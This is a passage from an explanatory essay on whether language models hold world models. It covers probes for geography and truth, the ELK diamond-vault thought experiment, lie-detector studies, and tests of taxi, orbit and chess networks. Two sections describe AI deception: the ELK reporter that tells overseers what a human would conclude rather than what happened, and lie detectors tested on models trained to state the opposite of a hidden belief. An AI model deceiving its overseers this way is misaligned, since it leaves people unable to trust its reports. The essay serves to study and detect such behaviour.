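Karkada and colleagues' results suggest that the contrast between a map or timeline and word associations is misleading. Neighbouring towns occur among similar words because they share weather, railways and local politics. Word associations therefore partly reflect how the world is arranged, and a network that learned only associations would still have learned something true about the world. There is some evidence that text is a rich source of this information. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares image models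 trained with and without captions. Linear probes for the locations of landmarks had an R² of 0.70 on a captioned model with 300 million weights and 0.39 on an image-only model with a billion, although the captioned model had also trained for longer.

The second reading seems right about where the information comes from, but it doesn't justify the common reply. GloVe models only which words people put near each other, so it fits Sutton's description better than any language model does, and it still contains a rough map. Sutton is therefore wrong if he thinks that a model of what people say can't contain facts about the world. But finding a map inside a language model doesn't show that it models anything more than what people say. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a study by Louwerse and Benesh which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, a place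 Tolkien made up. Karkada and colleagues' curve of the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them, even though those years were as long as any others.

Barenholtz recommends testing places whose location differs from what their names and associations suggest. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, would be a good example because it is in South America, but its residents speak French and pay in euros. A model that relied on word associations might put it near Europe. If a probe found it in the right place, that would suggest the model had combined explicit statements about Cayenne's location with its other knowledge of geography.

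Another useful test is to ask about places that nobody has described. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models coordinates in Los Angeles and London, asked them to describe each location, and compared the descriptions with Airbnb listings. Without further training, two of the models did worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and the third did only slightly better. After training on listings with the coordinates written as text, the models recalled the training locations well. In neighbourhoods left out of training, however, they did worse than models that received each location as a continuous numerical code. The text-trained models seem to have learned something more like a lookup table than a map, though this may be partly because a string of digits is a poor way to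 give a language model a location.

Neither kind of test can distinguish where people believe a place is from where it actually is, because almost everyone who writes about the location of Lyon, for example, gets it right.

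## Do truth probes find what is true or what people would say?

A model of the world and a model of speakers should give different answers to questions that people tend to get wrong. In the 1840s, for example, most English doctors thought that cholera came from bad air, but it mostly spreads through contaminated water. Suppose a network had read only what those doctors and their contemporaries wrote, and a researcher trained a *truth probe* on it, which classifies statements as true or false from the network's activations. If the probe classified the statement about water as true, that would be strong evidence against the target claim, but if it classified the statement about air as true, it would be tracking popular opinion.

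This makes truth probes the closest test of the target claim, but researchers have mostly used statements on which truth and popular opinion agree.

### A translator and a simulator

AI safety researchers described this problem before most of the probes existed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve the sequences that seem to end well. But a complicated sequence might leave a fake diamond in the vault, and its footage would look just as good.

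Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that accurately predicts such footage must in some sense have worked out what happened to the real diamond. They want to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own estimate of the situation into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who watched the footage would conclude.

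| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training cases are all like the top two rows, the reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake. One suggested remedy was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses that state only to choose randomly among the situations a person would consider possible.

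Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a chatbot that might learn either to tell the truth or to tell people what they already think is true. A truth probe is a very simple reporter, so the same ambiguity applies to it. But the vault's predictor has to predict correctly how actions affect a real room, so Christiano and colleagues can assume that it contains an estimate of reality to report. Sutton argues that a language model has no such estimate, so experiments with truth probes have to show both that the estimate exists and that the probe is reading it.

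### Looking for truth without labels

Human labels favour the simulator, so it is natural to try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", wrote one text that answered "Yes" and another that answered "No", and recorded a network's activations for each. From each set of activations they subtracted the average for its answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" were no longer the most obvious difference. They then trained a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text, by minimizing the average over all questions of

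(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add to one. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, this term is 0.01. The other term penalizes indecision, and here it is 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always answered 0.5 would be consistent, but its total would be 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which answers are true, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy.

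Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several questions answered incorrectly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations contained information that matched the right answer more often than the model's output did.

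The probe need not find the model's own estimate of the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero. Whether most people would say yes is also a property of a question, so a perfect human simulator has the same loss as a perfect direct translator. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute it.

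Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and the probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion.

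In another experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and always misclassified the ones about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' loss gave the answer Alice would have given. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

These probes look like human simulators, but other explanations are possible. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe could be detecting only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answer. The unsupervised methods seem to have found whichever feature was most prominent.

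Still, the experiments suggest a serious problem with using consistency to find a network's own beliefs. Like Andreas, Farquhar and colleagues expect a network that predicts internet text to represent the beliefs of many people, including political groups, cultures and celebrities. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so the probe might find any of them.

### What a character believes and what the story says

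Representing a character's beliefs separately from the facts helps a network predict stories. Suppose Maya leaves her keys in a drawer, and her brother moves them to a coat pocket while she is out. To predict both where Maya will look and where the keys will turn up, the network needs to represent her false belief as well as the keys' actual location. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) argues that language models represent their own beliefs and other people's. Barenholtz cites it as an example of researchers decoding what a character in a story believes.

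If a network represents Maya's belief separately from the location of the keys, it doesn't just track the view of whichever person it is describing. But the location is a text-implied state, because the narrator has said where the keys are. The narrator can't be wrong about that, since nothing exists in the story beyond what the narrator says and what follows from it.

The same is true of probes that read whole situations out of a model's activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes texts that begin by listing what several beakers contain. A probe on the language models BART and T5 uses the activations for the words that gave a beaker's original contents to choose its final contents from all the possibilities. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) later used the name *propositional probes* for probes that monitor the world state in a model's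 activations as a set of propositions. In the beaker example, one proposition might be that the second beaker is empty.

A model's activations may not contain a complete representation of even the state a text implies. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects are moved in and out of boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not reliably recover the contents of all the boxes from the activations at the last token. The model may work out what is in a particular box only when the text requires it.

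A perfect propositional probe would show that a network had understood its input text. To test whether the network also represents what is true of the world, researchers need statements whose truth doesn't depend on that text.

### Truth, probability and common knowledge

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, which were small nonlinear networks, to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained each probe on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't rely on the vocabulary of one subject. They concluded that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is truthful, including one the model wrote itself.

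Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues failed to generalize in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for instance, did not carry over to statements containing the word "not". This is what we would expect if a probe had learned to detect words that belong together, since it would classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

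Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their experiments to distinguish truth from likely text. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and paired many of them with negations or opposites. Truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave to ordinary statements about cities. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that only detected likely text would therefore do well on the ordinary statements and badly on the negated ones.

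Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect likely text, using passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be improbable. By contrast, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words in the two larger models. "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and a correct translation from Spanish seem to have nothing in common except truth or something close to it.

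To see whether the models use this feature, Marks and Tegmark gave them two labelled examples, followed by a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They moved the activations for a false statement along the probe's direction, by the distance between the average false statement and the average true one. To measure the effect, they took the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" and computed

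(false statements after the edit − false statements before) / (true statements − false statements before)

For example, if the difference in probability was −0.80 for false statements, 0.80 for true ones and 0.56 for false ones after the edit, the effect would be (0.56 + 0.80) / (0.80 + 0.80), or 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model treats false statements exactly like true ones after the edit. They also ran the reverse edit, and tested everything on statements about Spanish words.

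| Where the direction comes from | How they found it | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Average of true minus average of false | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Average of likely minus average of unlikely | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

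The direction from statements about cities had a large effect on statements about Spanish, which is good evidence that the models use a fairly general feature when they judge statements. But a direction for likely text (bottom row) also worked surprisingly well, perhaps because the true statements about Spanish words were nearly always the more likely ones.

None of this evidence separates truth from common knowledge, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. All their statements were uncontroversial, so a feature for "widely believed" would fit them equally well.

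*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a feature would arise in pretraining because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Suppose half of all documents come from careful writers, who are right 95% of the time, and half from careless writers, who are right 60% of the time. The next statement is then correct 81% of the time after a correct statement and 64% of the time after an incorrect one. A network can therefore lower its loss by tracking whether the previous statement was correct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements occurred together. It quickly memorized individual facts, and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

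This explanation helps defenders of language models by showing how predicting text can teach a network to distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones. But the network has to judge correctness by what it has memorized from the text. In early Victorian medical texts, even careful doctors blamed cholera on bad air, though their other statements were more reliable than a quack's. A network trained on those texts would presumably learn a direction along which "cholera comes from bad air" counts as true.

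### Asking a flat-earther

Recent experiments have separated truth from the beliefs of the character a model is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy and a Victorian who blames disease on bad air. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions. The models also answered these questions in the role of a helpful assistant, for 8,916 answers in total.

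They measured how well probes from earlier work distinguished the true answers from the false ones. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up one of the characters, and every true answer followed the assistant's prompt, so a probe could score well by recognizing the prompt.

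Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. For example, the model was told that it was an astronomer who follows Ptolemy, then read, as its own reply, that the Earth goes round the Sun. One probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44. A version of Marks and Tegmark's probe adapted to chatbots did better, scoring 0.89.

Some of the probes had evidently learned to detect whether a reply followed instructions. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong sum higher, with scores between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception's scores were reversed on other tests too.

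Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the prompt told the model to always give the wrong answer. In these examples, the answer that obeyed the prompt was false and the true answer was improbable, so the probe could not rely on obedience or probability. It scored 0.98 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and at least 0.90 on all three models.

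When Llama is about to answer as a Victorian who blames disease on bad air, its activations still distinguish the modern answer from the Victorian one. This counts against a simple version of the target claim, in which a network represents only what the current speaker thinks. But von Klinski and colleagues define truth as the *default belief*, the answer the model consistently gives as a helpful assistant, and they discarded every question the assistant got wrong. The assistant is also a character, which developers trained to talk like a well-informed person of today, so the probe may be tracking what such a person would say.

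Other recent results cast doubt on whether probes reliably read a model's beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models. When a prompt induced the lying, the detectors worked better on more capable models. The study also tested 13 models trained to state the opposite of a hidden belief, which showed up in their written reasoning. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

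*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of statements and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If that is right, a probe would give much the same result when a model fluently recalled a popular mistake as when it recalled a fact.

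### Truths that the training text denies

A better test would use true statements that most of the training text denies. Famous misconceptions don't work well for this, because recent chatbots have been trained on the many web articles that correct them. Farquhar and colleagues tried unsupervised probes on Lin, Hilton and Evans's questions about misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the probes did poorly with an ordinary prompt and better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. A probe that had found the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on that instruction.

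The text must also contain enough evidence to work out the truth, because the activations can't add evidence. If the whole corpus suggested that bad air causes cholera, that would be the best inference a network could make. Researchers could train a model only on books published before 1850 and ask it about cholera, but they couldn't be sure that those books contained enough evidence against the bad-air theory.

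Researchers could be sure whether a probe finds what is true or what people would say if they wrote the training corpus themselves. Suppose the corpus describes a thousand invented lakes, each with fifty guidebook entries that state its depth, five boat logs that record soundings, and a few divers' accounts of how long it took to reach the bottom. These sources agree for 900 of the lakes. For the other hundred, the guidebooks copy an old mistake, such as a depth of 40 metres where the soundings and the dives both fit 60. The researchers train a language model on the whole corpus, then train a truth probe only on lakes where the sources agree, just as Christiano and colleagues would train a reporter on easy cases. They then test the probe on the statement that one such lake is 60 metres deep. A probe that reads the network's best estimate of the depth should classify the statement as true,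 while one that reads what people usually write should classify it as false.

People write boat logs too, so the network might store one number for the depth given in logs and another for the depth given in guidebooks, without treating either as the lake's actual depth. Researchers could help test this by changing the 60 in the activations to 80. If the network then predicts deeper soundings and longer dives, but still predicts that guidebooks will give 40, it is using the number as the lake's depth rather than as someone's opinion of it.

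If the probe found 60, it would show that predicting text can lead a network to a truth that most of its sources deny. A result of 40 would fit Sutton's description, but it would be weaker evidence because the probe could have been trained to detect the wrong feature. This happened with the linear probes that failed to find black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

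## Do the representations hold up when the situation changes?

A network could learn the depth of all those invented lakes and still have only a thousand unrelated facts. Defenders of language models usually make the stronger claim that the states a probe reads belong to an internal model that keeps working when something unusual happens. Researchers test this by changing the situation and checking whether the network's outputs are still consistent with each other.

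### Two routes to the same corner

Suppose two taxis bound for the same hotel reach the same street corner in Manhattan by different routes. Any series of turns that is legal for one is legal for the other. If they are at different corners, some series of turns is legal for only one of them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two tests on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The tests apply to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They use only the network's predictions, so they need no probe. A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

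The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The pair scores zero if the network accepts even one of 30 sampled continuations after one history but rejects it after the other.

The *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different states. Suppose a taxi can go north or east from corner A, and north or west from corner B. "East" is then legal only at A. If the network gives "east" a probability of 0.3 after a route to A and 0.2 after a route to B, it accepts the turn at both corners and has missed a real difference. Over many such pairs,

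distinction recall = real differences the network respects / all real differences

distinction precision = differences the network makes that are real / all differences it makes

Researchers had usually tested networks trained on board games by checking instead whether the next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test can be badly misleading, using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, and its distinction recall is zero. But with 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns rarely fill up.

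### A taxi network and its detours

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions between them. One network learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes with random traffic delays, and a third from random walks around the map. The networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion weights.

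All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes the first network produced for new trips were the shortest possible. Linear probes on their activations identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal turn that kept the destination within reach.

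| Trained on | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with delays | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

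At a 1% detour rate, a single unexpected turn was probably enough to ruin most of the routes where one occurred, even though a probe could find the taxi's position. The training routes average about 38 directions, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step affects at most about a third of routes (1 − 0.99³⁸ = 0.32), and the first network failed on 31% of all routes.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the routes that the random-walk network produced. The map had streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

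The distinction scores are somewhat unfair to the networks trained on shortest routes. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would reject many legal continuations and get a low recall. Compression is a fairer test, since a taxi that always takes the shortest route should continue the same way from a given corner to a given destination, however it got there. These networks did even worse on compression.

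The results also depend on the 1% threshold for accepting a token. In a smaller run, lowering it to 0.01% raised the random-walk network's compression score from 0.46 to 0.79, while its distinction recall was still 0.97. That network seems to have learned a good deal of the map.

The comparison between the networks suggests that the data are the main problem. Random walks include wrong turns of every kind, but routes chosen to be short never show what happens after one, which is the same kind of gap as in the diaries and the expert Othello games. Changing the training objective has helped only a little so far. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks on the shortest routes to predict up to eight tokens ahead and to match their own later activations. With 1% detours, the share of valid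 routes rose from 69% to 73%, and compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

A good model should also help with new tasks. Someone who understands why planets move can work out the forces on them as well as predict their positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

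They then tested whether the network had anything like Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If a planet moves twice as far away, the force falls to a quarter. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, trained it a little further, and asked for the force at the other points. Its answers were poor.

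On a larger set of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions of force. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, including one that was the cosine of the cosine of a mass, with no distance in it. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time. The odd formulas shouldn't be taken too literally, since the search has to return something even for very inaccurate predictions, but the contrast between the two sets of results is striking.

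The network may not have needed to learn the masses, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the results were nearly the same. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear.

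This result is awkward for both sides of the debate. The network predicted the motion of planets extremely well without representing the gravitational force that causes it, so good prediction is weak evidence of a deeper model. But the next token in its training data was always what happened next in a simulated solar system, not someone's opinion. The target claim therefore doesn't apply to this network, and imitating people can't be what kept it from learning the law of gravity.

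Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks like these merge states that allow the same next tokens. They trained one to follow a marker moving along a line of five positions. One move is illegal at each end, while the three middle positions allow the same moves. After a little more training on arbitrary labels for the positions, the network was more likely to confuse two middle positions than a middle position and an end. They found a similar tendency in networks trained on Othello. Merging the middle positions loses information that matters later, because those positions are at different distances from the ends.

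But the same study has evidence that a model can reuse what it learns from prediction. A transformer already trained on Othello moves learned to judge which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So the first network's knowledge of the board, though incomplete, was useful for a new task.

### Chess against an opponent looking for mistakes

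Detours chosen at random may miss a network's worst errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore had a program play chess against 24 small transformers, each trained only on lists of moves. The program always made legal moves and won as soon as the network replied with an illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity call a network *sound* if no legal sequence of moves can make it reply with an illegal move.

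The strongest attack looked one move ahead, using the network's own probabilities to choose the legal move after which an illegal reply was most likely. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this forced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. Yet on ordinary test games, networks trained on the largest sets of games predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. None of the 24 networks was sound, including those trained to predict the probabilities of all the legal moves at once, which comes close to teaching them the rules directly.

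A network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess seemed much more robust when games started from openings in its training data. The strongest attack then succeeded in only about 39% of games, but it succeeded in 86% when each game started with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on human games gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, which tends to keep the game in familiar positions. Many of the networks also became very unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length limit in the training data, although the rules of chess stay the same.

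Linear probes could read the board from these networks, so Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the probe's board was related to the moves the networks made. One attack chose whichever move made the probe's reading most wrong. If the network chose its moves from that board, this attack should have been good at causing illegal replies, but it had a lower success rate than random moves, 54% against 67%, on the network trained on 10 million random games. Training a network to predict the board along with the next move made almost no difference to soundness. When the attack caused the Lichess network to make an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the network made the move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out.

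Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probe decodes has little causal influence on the next move in most of these networks. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's experiments, in which removing a piece from the activations of a similar network changed its moves to match the new position. The results probably differ because Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, whose activations feed directly into the scores for the next token. By then it is too late for the network to use a board to work out which moves are legal, so the board in that layer may be left over from earlier computation. Their results are good evidence that an accurate reading of the board doesn't guarantee legal moves, but they don't show that the network never uses a board at an earlier layer.

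### Do larger models fail in the same way?

The taxi, orbit and chess networks are tiny by current standards, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. A chatbot has read street directions, physics textbooks and the rules of chess, so these experiments don't show that it would collapse after a wrong turn or invent a new law of gravity. Those failures have so far been found only in small models trained for one task. There is less evidence on larger models, and it is less dramatic.

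In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight large language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. For the compression test, they took two sets of clues that left exactly the same arrangements possible and asked whether a further clue could also be true. GPT-4 answered consistently for only 21% of pairs, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, for 53%.

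This measure is strict, because a model passes only if it gives matching answers for all five further clues. Suppose it judges each clue correctly 84% of the time and makes errors at random. The two answers about a clue then match with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, and all five pairs match with probability 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. So GPT-4's score is what we would expect from a model that usually judged each clue correctly, which is very different from having no model of the seating. Developers have also released much stronger models since then.

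The orbit study tested three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun, but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. These models could all have recited Newton's law, so they failed because they didn't recognize that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and a person given the same unlabelled numbers might not have thought of gravity either.

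### Maps that exist only in a prompt

A stronger test for a large model is to give it a world that it can't have read about. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) did this with unrelated words arranged on a grid. The prompt lists the words visited on a long walk around the grid, where each step moves to a neighboring word, but never shows the grid. Park and colleagues had earlier found that a model's activations for the words come to reflect their positions on the grid as the walk gets longer. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights.

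They then tested whether the models could use the map. In one task, the models had to name a word that could come next in the walk. They did this reliably when the walk was in their own reply and they only had to continue it. When the walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, they often failed. Yet the activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

In another task, the prompt followed the walk with about ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and then asked for a new word's partner. The best results were about 40% correct, on a grid of 16 words. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models got more than 75% right, so the rule wasn't their main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues describe the representations as largely *inert*, meaning that a researcher can decode them but they play no causal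 role in the answer. The team also tested leading commercial models that write out long chains of reasoning, which had some success but weren't reliable.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved the results without changing the models' weights. Before the question, they gave the model worked examples from other worlds, each with its own walk, its own arrangement of fruit names on a grid, and a solved problem. None of these examples revealed where the fruits were in the final question. With up to 32 examples, accuracy rose for all nine models they tested, which came from seven families. It also rose when the examples used a differently shaped map.

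Probes could tell which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without the worked examples, but the examples moved the map to directions in the activations nearly at right angles to the original ones. Matsutani and colleagues then removed the map from the activations and compared the damage with that from removing a random part of the same size. The map mattered more when the prompt included examples, which is good evidence that the examples made the models rely on it more.

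These findings are compatible, because Lepori and colleagues' result applies to prompts with no worked examples. The papers differ mainly on how deep the limitation goes. Lepori and colleagues present it as a shortfall in current models, whereas the later results suggest that the models have the map and can often use it after seeing a few similar problems solved. "Inert" is therefore too strong a word for a representation in general, since a model may use the same one under some prompts but not others. It is also harder to interpret a probe's failure when the situation changes, because a probe that Matsutani and colleagues trained on prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them, although the model had the map in both cases.

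These results support the common reply less than it might seem. If a model's use of a map depends on how the prompt is arranged, finding the map is weak evidence that the model will act on it when something unexpected happens. A person who has learned a neighbourhood by walking around it can normally say what is two streets north without first seeing the same problem solved for other towns.

### Are people's models any better?

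A defender of language models can reply that people's models are patchy too. Many drivers know one way to work and get lost when the police close a road. Vafa and colleagues' comparison with Kepler also supports this reply. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the early 1600s without a law of gravity, which Newton published only in 1687. If the orbit network has no world model because it lacks Newton's law, then Kepler had no world model either. Animal breeders also predicted the traits of offspring long before Mendel had a theory of genetics.

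This seems a good answer to anyone who infers from incoherent outputs that a network has no model of the world at all. A perfect score on these tests is a very high standard, and neither study by Vafa and colleagues tests people for comparison. Most casual chess players would probably make an illegal move eventually if a hostile program could see their every inclination and tried to trick them. The taxi test also requires something that drivers never have to do. The network sees no street signs, so after an unexpected turn it has to work out its position from the list of turns alone.

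But the reply doesn't excuse every failure. Most drivers can recover from one wrong turn in a city they know, while the network trained on shortest routes usually couldn't. People can also repair a patchy model in ways these networks can't. A driver who ends up on the wrong avenue can read the sign, change course, and probably remember the closed street the next day, whereas the taxi network's weights stay the same however many routes it gets wrong.

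## How does predicting the effects of one's own actions differ from representing the world?

Probes could find the taxi's position more than 90% of the time, but the network failed to navigate correctly after an unexpected turn. A record of taxi journeys contains information about where the taxi is, which way the driver will turn next, and where any given turn would lead. Any record in which actions alternate with observations contains the same three kinds of information. In the table, *h* is the history so far, *a* is the next action and *o* is the observation that follows it.

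| What a model can learn | Meaning | In the diary of the house |
|---|---|---|
| State | How things stand after *h* | It is 18 degrees inside and 8 outside |
| Behaviour, *p*(*a* \| *h*) | Which action comes next in the record | The diarist will turn the heating on |
| Consequences, *p*(*o* \| *h*, *a*) | What follows a given action | It will be 19 degrees an hour later |

A model can have any one of these without the others. Someone who knows the temperature but not what the switch on the wall does knows only the state. If the diarist turns the heating on at six every evening, a model can predict this perfectly from the clock, without tracking the temperature or knowing what heating is for. And if the diary records only "warmer" or "colder", a model can learn that "warmer" follows the heating in any ordinary winter without knowing the temperature or when the diarist tends to feel cold.

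### What Sutton means by a model

Sutton's complaint is that language models learn what people do, rather than what happens as a result. In his interview with Patel, he described the material they learn from as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He wants knowledge of consequences, and said, "Your knowledge is about if you do some action, what will happen."

Sutton has since become stricter about the word "model". In a July 2026 talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, he said that he never calls a mere neural network a "model", which he considers an abuse of the word, and reserves the term for transition models (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, a Chinese news report). He also criticized people who treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator. His example of a question that a model should answer was whether he would be happy if he accepted a certain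 job.

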